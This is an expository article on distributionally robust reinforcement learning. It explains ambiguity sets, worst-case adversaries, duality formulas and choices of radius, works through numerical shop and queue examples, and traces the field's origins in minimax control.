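# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning: ambiguity sets, adversary models, and the gap between discrete and continuous spaces

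## What does distributionally robust reinforcement learning try to guarantee?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions, where each decision brings an immediate reward and affects the situation in which the next one is made. An algorithm usually learns a policy from a simulator or recorded data, and the policy is then used elsewhere, such as on a physical robot, in a warehouse, or in next year's market. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning looks for policies that still do well when the probabilities there differ from those in training. It replaces the single estimated probability distribution, called the nominal model, with a set of distributions around it, and judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in that set. The set is usually called the ambiguity set, though many papers call it the uncertainty set.

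### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the system occupies a state $S_t$, a controller (the learner or decision maker) takes an action $A_t$, and the system moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. The controller then collects a reward $r(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})$, a number that is larger for better outcomes. The transition kernel $P$ gives the distribution of the next state for each state and action:

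$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a).$$

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so this formula leaves out the earlier history.

A policy is the controller's rule for acting. In its simplest form it is a function $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Later rewards count for less than early ones: a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so the discounted total is

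$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1}).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a policy is the expectation of the total, from a given starting state and under a given kernel:

$$V_\pi^P(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi^P[\,G \mid S_0 = s\,].$$

Searching through all policies for the one with the highest value would be hopeless in most problems. The Bellman equation makes the search unnecessary by linking the best achievable value in one state to the best achievable values one step later:

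$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side to any initial guess for $V$ converges to the solution, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Nearly all reinforcement learning algorithms are based on some version of this equation.

For example, suppose a shop sells one product. Each morning the shopkeeper orders a high or low quantity before knowing whether that day's demand will be high or low. The reward is 1 if the order matches demand and 0 otherwise, and the state is yesterday's demand. In the nominal model, demand is high with probability 0.5 each day, regardless of the order or yesterday's demand. Either order therefore matches with probability 0.5, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the Bellman equation reduces to $V = 0.5 + 0.9V$, which gives $V = 5$. Every ordering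 rule has this value, so under the nominal model the shopkeeper has no reason to prefer one rule to another.

### The worst-case objective

Suppose the figure of 0.5 came from a short sales record, so the shopkeeper does not trust it and thinks the probability of high demand could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) uses a distinction from decision analysis between "uncertainty", which is randomness with known probabilities, and "ambiguity", which means the probabilities themselves are unknown. In the shop, the daily variation between high and low demand is uncertainty, and the range from 0.3 to 0.7 expresses ambiguity.

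To deal with ambiguity, the theory imagines an opponent, the adversary, who may pick any law in the ambiguity set and who picks so as to hurt the controller. In the shop, the adversary may set the chance of high demand anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Up to notation, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the general problem as

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \inf_{\kappa \in K}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi,\kappa}[\,G\,].$$

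Here $G$ is the discounted total reward defined earlier, $\Pi$ is the set of policies available to the controller, $K$ is the set of rules by which the adversary may choose laws, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state. Supremum and infimum generalize maximum and minimum to cases where no single choice attains the extreme.

For a fixed policy, the infimum in the formula is the lowest expected total that an adversary with full knowledge of the policy can force. If the true law is in the set, the policy earns at least this much on average. The supremum then selects the policy with the highest such lower bound. The adversary is a way to compute a bound that holds for every law in the set, and using it does not assume that customers or the weather are hostile. If the set contains only one law, the adversary has no choice and the problem is an ordinary MDP, as Li, Hu and colleagues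 (2026) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*.

The floor applies to the average return, so a shopkeeper with a high floor can still have a terrible month. The floor also guarantees nothing if the true law lies outside the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* addresses this second weakness by using an observed history of the system to build a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case over that region, so the floor holds with probability at least $1-\beta$. But the confidence region only accounts for estimation error in a system that doesn't change. If the shop's customers change their habits next spring, careful analysis of last year's records can't ensure that the new law lies inside the set.

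If the ambiguity set is very large, the resulting policy tends to perform badly under usual conditions. Wang and colleagues describe a balance: a weak adversary leaves the controller unprepared for shifts that do occur, while an overly strong one makes it prepare for scenarios that never will. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025), from a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how often this protection hurts performance. It compares a regulator designed against the worst disturbance of a given size with the standard regulator, whose design ignores disturbances. In simulations of a car suspension and a chemical reactor, the worst-case design did better in only about 30% of cases. This isn't a defect by the criterion's own standard, which concerns the worst case and not the typical one, but anyone who adopts the criterion should want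 the protection enough to accept worse performance in typical cases.

The shop's guaranteed minimum return depends both on the range allowed for the chance of high demand, 0.3 to 0.7, and on whether the adversary picks that chance before or after seeing the day's order.

Learning is harder than planning, where the ambiguity set is known and the task is to solve the max-min problem. In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the controller has only samples from the nominal environment and must use them to find a policy that performs well under distributions that did not generate them. Li and colleagues note that finite-time guarantees of global convergence had been almost entirely limited to problems with finitely many states. Some papers use "distributionally robust MDP" only for a model in which the adversary picks a probability distribution over kernels instead of a single kernel.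 According to Wang and colleagues, the two models are equivalent for evaluating and optimising policies.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The oldest motive is estimation error. Iyengar describes the usual practice at the time as estimating transition probabilities from frequencies in historical data and treating them as the true values, and warns that the optimal policy can be quite sensitive to errors in these estimates. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours actions whose values the estimates happen to overstate.

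A simulator can also contain errors that more simulated data will never reveal. To simulate a robot arm, an engineer has to supply values for joint friction, actuator gains and the masses of the links. Roboticists call the loss of performance caused by errors in such values the sim-to-real gap, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of 17 robust algorithms, describes it as a longstanding obstacle. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap into differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards, and lists distributionally robust learning among the remedies for transition differences. Work in this area usually keeps the reward fixed for convenience. *DR-SAC* (2025), for example, which develops a robust deep learning algorithm, omits reward perturbations because their analysis is similar.

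A wrong friction coefficient in a simulator stays wrong by the same amount, so an adversary who picks one distribution and keeps it is a fair model of the error. Demand in a shop may drift, with a new distribution every day. For that case, Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary who may pick a new distribution at each step.

Hidden variables cause a subtler problem. Suppose school holidays affect demand in the shop for weeks at a time, but the state records only yesterday's demand. Sales from ten days ago then contain information about today that the state omits, so no transition kernel on two states can describe the shop correctly. For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose an adversary whose choices may depend on the entire history, because a partly hidden environment looks that way to the controller. In their commercial example, an algorithm learns to bid in second-price auctions,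 where the winner pays the runner-up's bid and truthful bidding is a safe strategy. It is then used in first-price auctions, where truthful bidding is no longer safe and competitors may adjust to its past bids. A full model of those competitors may be too complicated to specify or solve, so the adversary stands in for them.

### Neighbouring approaches

Several other methods are called robust or have a similar aim. The usual one in robotics is domain randomization, which *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes as sampling the simulator's parameters from broad distributions during training. The standard objective then averages performance over the sampled parameters, so a policy can do well on average and still fail badly under some of them.

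Risk-sensitive objectives keep a single probability law and change the attitude to risk, for instance by maximising the expected value of a nonlinear utility of the total reward. But Wang and colleagues recall that conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of the average outcome in the bad tail, equals a worst-case expectation over a particular ambiguity set, so in some cases caution about random outcomes and caution about the model require the same calculation.

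Attacks on observations falsify what the controller sees without changing how the environment behaves. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate functions for the two: an observation function maps the true state to a percept, and a transition function governs how the state changes. An ambiguity set around the transition kernel covers changes to the transition function only.

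### Origins in minimax control

Worst-case design is older than reinforcement learning. Control engineers minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so they choose controls that minimise the maximum cost over possible disturbances. Rawlings and Mannini trace this approach to Bulgakov's work on accumulating disturbances in the 1940s, and say Soviet and Western researchers began to pursue it seriously in the 1960s. Witsenhausen treated the subject at MIT in *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966). Two years later he warned that a global minimax point need not be a local one, even though a global minimum is always a local minimum. Methods that look for points where no small change helps can therefore miss the solution. Rawlings and Mannini think the field neglected this warning for decades.

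Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973), in *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, proposed dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation, as a general way to solve such problems. They assigned no probabilities to the unknown quantities and assumed only that they belong to given sets. This is equivalent to using the largest possible ambiguity set, which contains every probability distribution over the permitted disturbances, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst disturbance. Distributional robustness lies between this extreme and full trust in a single distribution.

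Work on MDPs with imprecise transition probabilities began in the same year, with Satia and Lave, and continued through White and Eldeib in 1994 and Bagnell and colleagues in 2001. Iyengar raised two practical objections to this research. It required the transition matrix to lie in a polytope, a region with flat sides, without explaining how to construct one from data, and solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving the ordinary one. Economists had worked out axioms for decision makers who hold several probability laws at once, but paid little attention to computation.

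Two 2005 papers brought these threads together. Iyengar (2005) adopted a condition called rectangularity from the economists Epstein and Schneider. It requires that the adversary's choice in one state and at one time not limit its choices elsewhere. Under this condition, Iyengar proved that the Bellman equation has a robust counterpart, with a minimum over transition laws inside the maximum over actions. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, derived a similar recursion from a game between a controller and "nature". The two projects overlapped, and Iyengar acknowledged in a report that Nilim and El Ghaoui were first to use ambiguity sets based on statistical confidence regions. But Iyengar objected that their 2002 technical report stated the recursion without proving that it gives the robust value, and that the recursion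 needed convex sets. By 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui had a proof that covered possibly nonconvex sets.

Their paper also includes a path-planning example, in which the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical one. This is unsurprising, since the robust strategy optimises that quantity. More interestingly, the advantage survived when the level of uncertainty was only a crude guess, as it often will be in practice. The result that did most to make the approach usable concerned computing time. For sets built from likelihood or entropy bounds, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* reduced the adversary's problem at each state and action to minimising a convex function of one variable. In the discounted infinite-horizon case, this raises the computing time by a factor of only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$,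 where $\varepsilon$ is the required accuracy.

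## How does the shape of the ambiguity set determine the worst case?

The one-variable problem that Nilim and El Ghaoui solved at each state and action is the adversary's problem. The controller has taken an action, the nominal model gives a law $p$ for the next state, and every possible next state $x$ already has a value $V(x)$, with the reward included. The lowest expected value that a law $q$ in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ can give is

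$$\inf_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[V].$$

Most ambiguity sets in the literature are balls, which contain every probability law within a given distance, the radius, of $p$. Modellers can measure this distance in many ways, and the adversary's best choice depends a good deal on which one they use.

To see the differences, suppose the next state is worth 0, 5 or 10, with nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The nominal mean is 7.5 and the variance is 11.25.

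### Five balls

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(q,p) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |q(x) - p(x)|.$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the total variation distance between two laws equals the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move up to a tenth of the total probability to any states it chooses. It moves 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, which changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and lowers the mean to 6.5.

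Divergence balls limit the likelihood ratio $L(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, the factor by which the adversary inflates or deflates the probability of each state. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log L(x)$, and the chi-squared divergence is $\mathbb{E}_p[(L-1)^2]$. Both belong to the Cressie-Read family, which robust learning papers usually write as

$$D_{f_k}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_p[f_k(L)], \qquad f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}, \qquad k > 1.$$

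KL is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. At $k=2$ the function is $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, so an $f_2$ radius of 0.02 is the same as a chi-squared radius of 0.04 if the chi-squared divergence is defined without the factor of one half. Kuhn and colleagues leave this factor out, while Duchi and Namkoong (2018) include it in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, so equal chi-squared radii in two papers can describe different sets. According to *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026), a law lies in the $f_k$ ball of radius $\delta$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_p[L^k] \le 1 + k(k-1)\delta$. With $k=2$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the mean square of the likelihood ratio may not exceed 1.04.

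A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability travels. The modeller chooses a cost $c(x,y)$ for moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $y$. A transport plan $\xi(x,y)$ says how much goes from each $x$ to each $y$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns $p$ into $q$:

$$W_c(p,q) = \inf_{\xi} \sum_{x,y} c(x,y)\,\xi(x,y).$$

Suppose the cost of moving probability between two states, per unit of probability, is the difference in their values, and the budget is 0.5. Moving 0.05 of probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0 costs $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ and lowers the mean to 7.0. Moving 0.1 from the state worth 5 to the state worth 0 has the same cost and lowers the mean by the same amount, so the worst-case distribution isn't unique. If every move costs 1 per unit of probability regardless of distance, the Wasserstein ball becomes the total variation ball.

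### From many probabilities to one number

With thousands of possible next states, the adversary has thousands of probabilities to choose, and in a continuous space it has infinitely many. Duality reduces the adversary's problem to a search over one or two numbers.

For KL, the argument takes a few lines. Kuhn and colleagues recall a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which implies that for any bounded function $g$,

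$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) \ge \mathbb{E}_q[g] - \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{g}].$$

Take $g = -V/\lambda$ for some positive number $\lambda$, multiply by $\lambda$ and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] \ge -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-V/\lambda}\bigr] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p).$$

Every law in the ball has divergence at most $\delta$, so putting $\delta$ in place of the divergence gives a lower bound that holds for the whole ball. The best choice of $\lambda$ makes the bound exact:

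$$\inf_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_q[V] = \sup_{\lambda > 0}\Bigl\{-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-V/\lambda}\bigr] - \lambda\delta\Bigr\}.$$

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(x)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, with $\delta = 0.02$, the best $\lambda$ is about 17.8 and the worst-case mean is about 6.81.

The dual variable $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case mean falls as the radius grows. When $\lambda$ is about 18, for example, raising the radius from 0.02 to 0.021 lowers the mean by about 0.018. The adversary stays close to the nominal law when $\lambda$ is large and concentrates probability on bad states when it is small.

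The $f_k$ ball needs two prices at first: $\lambda$ for the limit on the divergence, and $\beta$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. With both in place, the adversary minimises

$$\beta - \lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[L\,(V-\beta) + \lambda f_k(L)\bigr]$$

over the likelihood ratio, and it can do so one state at a time with ordinary calculus. Optimising over $\lambda$ then removes it and leaves a search over $\beta$ alone. Duchi and Namkoong prove the result for losses. For rewards, *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) states it as

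$$\sup_{\beta}\Bigl\{\beta - c_k(\delta)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(\beta - V)_+^{k'}\bigr]\bigr)^{1/k'}\Bigr\}, \quad k' = \tfrac{k}{k-1}, \quad c_k(\delta) = (1+k(k-1)\delta)^{1/k},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. In this form $\beta$ is a threshold. States worth more than $\beta$ drop out of the formula, because the adversary has taken away all their probability.

In the example with $k=2$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the best $\beta$ is about 24.3. This is above every value, so no state drops out, and the formula reduces to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

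$$7.5 - \sqrt{2 \times 0.02 \times 11.25} \approx 6.83.$$

If the chi-squared radius grew to 1.8, the threshold would fall to 10 and the state worth 10 would lose all its probability. The KL and $f_2$ answers are close because every $f_k$ has the same curvature at $t=1$, so these balls are nearly alike when the radius is small. The balls differ more at larger radii, and Duchi and Namkoong note that a smaller $k$ gives a more cautious criterion. A smaller $k$ also makes the robust value harder to estimate from data.

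For Wasserstein balls, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, use the dual

$$\sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\Bigl\{-\lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Bigl[\inf_{y}\bigl(V(y) + \lambda\, c(x,y)\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport. From each state $x$, the adversary chooses the destination $y$ that minimizes the value plus the transport penalty. In the example, when $\lambda$ is below 1, every move to the state worth 0 lowers this sum, and the expression equals $7.5\lambda - 0.5\lambda = 7\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the adversary moves nothing, and the expression equals $7.5 - 0.5\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 1$, where the value is 7.0, as before. Wang and colleagues also show that, for non-negative values, $\lambda$ never has to exceed the largest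 value divided by the radius. That limit is 20 here, so the search only has to cover the interval from 0 to 20.

The remaining difficulty is the minimisation over $y$, which is trivial with three states but can be hard when $V$ is a neural network on a continuous space. Duchi and Namkoong gave this as a reason to prefer divergences, arguing that Wasserstein problems had tractable reformulations only in restrictive cases.

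Total variation hardly needs a dual. The adversary removes the best $\delta$ of probability and puts it on the worst state.

For finite problems, computing time is no longer a strong reason to avoid any of the divergence or norm balls. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, treat a harder case, in which the adversary divides one budget among all the actions in a state. They reduce each step of the robust Bellman recursion to a few small projection problems and report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers. They also warn that a faster shortcut in earlier work lets the adversary choose "probabilities" that may be negative or fail to sum to 1. This excess freedom can make the resulting policies overcautious.

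| Ball | Radius | Worst-case probabilities of 0, 5, 10 | Worst-case mean | Mean if a state worth −20 exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| $f_2$ (half of chi-squared) | 0.02 | 0.1447, 0.3447, 0.5106 | 6.83 | 6.83 |
| KL | 0.02 | 0.1497, 0.3389, 0.5114 | 6.81 | 6.81 |
| Wasserstein, cost = difference in value | 0.5 | 0.15, 0.3, 0.55 (one of several) | 7.0 | 7.0 |

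The values in the fourth column depend on the radii chosen, so they don't rank the balls by caution. A total variation radius is an amount of probability, while a Wasserstein radius has the units of the cost, so 0.1 of one can't be compared directly with 0.5 of the other. Raising the chi-squared radius from 0.04 to about 0.089 would also lower the mean to 6.5. Some radii can be partly compared, however. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which is 0.1 for a KL divergence of 0.02. The KL ball in the table therefore lies inside the total variation ball, and its worst case must be milder.

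### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

If we add a state worth −20 that has probability zero under the nominal model, the total variation adversary moves its 0.1 there, and the mean drops to $7.5 - 0.1 \times 30 = 4.5$. The KL and $f_2$ answers stay the same, however low the new state's value is.

The explanation is absolute continuity. A law $q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $p$ if it gives probability zero to everything that has probability zero under $p$. Suppose the adversary puts probability 0.1 on a state $x$ whose nominal probability $p(x)$ is tiny. Under KL, that state contributes $0.1 \log(0.1/p(x))$ to the divergence, which grows without limit as $p(x)$ goes to zero. Under total variation, the divergence is half of the probability added plus half of the probability removed elsewhere, however unlikely the state was. Kuhn and colleagues give the general rule that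 a divergence forces absolute continuity when its function $f$ grows faster than linearly. KL, chi-squared and every $f_k$ with $k>1$ meet this condition, but total variation does not.

Two conventions can hide the difference. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature on total variation uses a restricted ball that also requires absolute continuity, and with that ball the answer in the example would stay at 6.5. For KL, if the order of the arguments is reversed so that the ball limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)$ instead of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$, the adversary can put up to $1 - e^{-\delta}$ of probability on new states, or about 0.02 for a radius of 0.02. Kuhn and colleagues call this reversed ball a likelihood ambiguity set because, with discrete data, it contains the distributions under which the observations are sufficiently likely.

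An older review with the same title, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), calls it "popping" when a zero-probability outcome gains probability in the worst case, and "suppressing" when a possible outcome loses all its probability. Suppression can matter in long-run problems, where a controller may depend on being able to return to some state. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small enough radius prevents it when the adversary has a separate budget for each state and action. If the smallest positive nominal probability is $p_\wedge$, a KL radius below $\log(1/(1-p_\wedge))$ or an $f_k$ radius below $p_\wedge/k$ is enough. In the example these limits are about 0.105 and 0.05, so a radius of 0.02 is below both.

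According to Wang and colleagues, the choice between divergence and Wasserstein balls depends on the kind of error expected. Divergence balls protect against a model that lists the right outcomes but gives them the wrong probabilities, while Wasserstein balls protect against errors in the outcomes themselves. A shopkeeper who knows that demand is either high or low, but not how often it is each, faces the first kind of error. A robot simulator with the wrong friction coefficient is an example of the second, because the real arm stops a few millimetres from where the simulator puts it, possibly at a position the simulator never produces.

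This distinction can change which action is best. Suppose the controller could instead take an action that, in the nominal model, leads with certainty to a state worth 7. Under the nominal model, the original action is better, 7.5 to 7. A KL or $f_2$ ball around a certain outcome contains only that outcome, so the certain action keeps its value of 7, which is higher than the original action's worst-case value of 6.81 or 6.83. The total variation adversary can still move a tenth of the probability to the state worth 0, which lowers the certain action to 6.3, compared with 6.5 for the original. The Wasserstein adversary lowers it to 6.5, compared with 7.0. The certain action is therefore better under the KL and $f_2$ balls, and the original action is better under the other two. The KL and $f_2$ balls' inability to change a certain outcome is a serious weakness when the nominal model is a deterministic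 simulator, because a KL ball around its transition law contains only that law, and the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one.

A weakness of Wasserstein balls is that the worst case depends on the chosen transport cost. In the table, the state worth −20 made no difference because the cost was the difference in value, so moving probability to a worse state used up the budget in proportion to the harm. Suppose instead that the cost is distance in centimetres, and that the state worth −20 is over the edge of a tabletop, one centimetre from the state worth 10. A budget of only 0.05 then lets the adversary move 0.05 of the probability over the edge, which lowers the controller's expected value by 1.5. Whether this is too pessimistic depends on whether the robot's position could really be off by a centimetre.

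*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that Wasserstein balls also produce more believable worst cases. In its numerical comparison, the worst law from a Burg entropy ball (another name for the likelihood set above) was asymmetric and had disconnected support, while the Wasserstein version matched intuition about uncertain demand. This evidence is modest because the comparison covers only one divergence and relies on intuition to judge realism. The bound holds even if the worst-case law is unrealistic, but an absurd law suggests that the set includes laws nobody was worried about.

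### Conditional value at risk

Another ball limits the likelihood ratio directly, with $L(x) \le 1/\alpha$ for every state and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The adversary multiplies the probabilities of the worst states by $1/\alpha$ until they sum to 1. The worst-case mean is then the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, which is conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, stated for rewards.

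Take $\alpha = 0.5$ in the example. The worst half of the outcomes consists of the 0.1 at value 0, the 0.3 at value 5, and 0.1 of the probability at value 10. Its average is $(0 + 1.5 + 1)/0.5 = 5$. The dual gives the same answer:

$$\sup_\beta\Bigl\{\beta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_p[(\beta - V)_+]\Bigr\} = 10 - 2 \times 2.5 = 5.$$

This is the $f_k$ dual with $k'=1$ and $1/\alpha$ in place of $c_k(\delta)$, and Duchi and Namkoong treat it as the limiting case $k = \infty$. They also interpret the robust criterion as performance on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the nominal population, because a law satisfies the bound exactly when it could describe such a subpopulation. No one has to specify the subpopulation in advance.

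Kuhn and colleagues cite results of Artzner, Delbaen and others showing that every coherent risk measure (one that satisfies a standard list of axioms) that also meets a continuity condition is a worst-case expectation over some set of probability distributions. For the divergence balls, Duchi and Namkoong say that the robust value is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different levels, although they find it challenging to determine exactly which group sizes a given radius corresponds to.

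These equivalences apply to a single step, but in an MDP the adversary acts at every step, and the likelihood ratios multiply. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ratio for a ten-step trajectory can reach $2^{10} = 1024$, so the robust value can be far lower than the average over the worst half of total returns.

### Choosing the radius

Duchi and Namkoong explain that if sampling error is the only worry, a divergence radius should shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, while protection against a real change in the environment calls for a radius that stays fixed as data accumulate. For small radii, the KL or $f_2$ worst case is roughly the mean minus $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations, and the usual one-sided 95% confidence bound is the mean minus $1.645/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. The two agree when $\delta \approx 1.35/n$, so a radius of 0.02 suits about 68 observations.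 With ten times as many, the radius in the example would be 0.002 and the worst-case mean about 7.29. This calculation holds for one state and action with fixed next-state values. A guarantee for a whole MDP needs larger sets because it has to hold at every state and action together.

Absolute continuity is a problem here as well. An outcome with a true probability of 0.01 has about an even chance of not appearing in 68 observations. If it doesn't appear, no KL ball of any radius around the observed frequencies contains the true law. The confidence bound on the mean can still be approximately right, but the claim that the true law lies in the set is false. A Wasserstein ball can include laws that give unseen outcomes positive probability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018) centres such a ball on observed data and obtains a guarantee for one stage from a concentration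 inequality, which limits how far the observed frequencies are likely to be from the true law. The guarantee then extends to many stages with no loss of confidence.

Experts can judge the size of some balls more easily than others. In the shop, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 around a nominal 0.5 is a total variation ball of radius 0.2, and a shopkeeper can say whether that range seems right. If the transport cost is distance, an engineer can read a Wasserstein radius as an average displacement. With CVaR, an expert can decide how small a group should still count. A KL radius has no such everyday meaning, so it may be most practical to translate it with Pinsker's inequality, which shows that a radius of 0.02 lets the probability of any event change by at most 10 percentage points.

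The third option is to tune the divergence and radius. Duchi and Namkoong, who work on prediction and not control, consider the right choice of both an important open question and offer two heuristics. The first is to sort the training data by the value to be predicted, divide them into five groups, and select the settings that do best on held-out data from the worst group. The second is to tune on a small extra dataset from a population known to be harder than average. Both worked well in their simulations, but the formal guarantee still covers only distributions inside the chosen ball. A natural counterpart in reinforcement learning would be to tune on a few deliberately altered simulators, though the result would depend on how well the alterations were chosen.

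Duchi and Namkoong also measured how much a larger set hurts performance when the nominal model is roughly right. They trained classifiers on 100 simulated points and tested them as the true class boundary rotated away from its original position. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most cautious setting, $k = 1.5$, did best.

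When the radius is large enough, actions with very different nominal risks can have the same robust value. In the three-state example, the state worth 0 has nominal probability 0.1, so a KL radius of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ lets the adversary put all the probability on it, which makes the worst-case mean 0. An action that leads to that state with nominal probability 0.9 also has a worst-case mean of 0, so the controller has no reason to prefer the safer action.

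## Should the ambiguity surround the transition law or the noise behind it?

The balls in the previous section surround the law of the next state, one ball for each state and action. A modeller who knows how a system works can put the same balls around something else, namely the random input that drives it. The noise formulation writes the system as

$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, W_t),$$

where the controller knows the function $f$, and $W_t$ is random noise. "Noise" here means any random input, such as customer demand, asset returns or the time between arrivals. The nominal model is a law $\mu_0$ for $W$. The adversary may replace $\mu_0$ with another law from a ball around it, but has no power over $f$. This is common in control theory. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, for example, the adversary's only move is to pick the law of the disturbance, and *Distributionally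 Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) likewise takes the transition function as given.

### The same systems in two notations

Every noise model has a transition kernel. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

$$P^\mu(B \mid x, a) = \mu\{w : f(x,a,w) \in B\},$$

which is the probability that the noise takes a value that sends the system into the set $B$.

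Ambiguity about the transition law can also be rewritten as ambiguity about the noise. Suppose the noise is a list that names one next state for every state and action, with each entry drawn from the kernel, and $f$ looks up the entry for the current pair. This $f$ is the same for every kernel, so the controller knows it, and only the law of the list is uncertain. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) proves that any finite MDP whose rewards take finitely many values has a representation with known dynamics and exogenous noise.

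But rewriting a model this way gives the controller no new information. To observe one value of the list, the controller would have to see what would have happened for every action in every state, while in a real system it sees only the transition that occurred. The noise formulation is useful when $W$ is simple and recordable, such as a customer's arrival time.

### Worst cases in a queue

Wang and colleagues give the example of a workshop that starts each job only after a customer orders it. Let $X_n$ be the time job $n$ waits before work on it starts, $A_n$ the service rate the manager chooses for it, and $W_n$ the gap between its arrival and the next one. Each job needs one unit of work, so service takes $1/A_n$, and

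$$X_{n+1} = (X_n + 1/A_n - W_n)^+,$$

with negative results again set to zero. The manager wants to keep both waiting times and the cost of fast service low.

Suppose a job waits 3 minutes and the service rate is 0.5 jobs per minute. Service takes 2 minutes, so the job leaves 5 minutes after it arrived. If the next job arrives 2 minutes after this one, it waits 3 minutes, and if it arrives 6 minutes after, it doesn't wait at all. If the nominal model assigns probability 0.5 to each of these gaps between arrivals, the mean wait for the next job is 1.5 minutes.

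A Wasserstein ball around the law of the gaps, with radius 0.5 and distance measured in minutes, lets the adversary shorten the 2-minute gap to 1 minute, which raises the mean wait to 2 minutes. The adversary could also spread the change differently, but the next job can never wait more than 5 minutes, because the server is free by then and a gap can't be negative.

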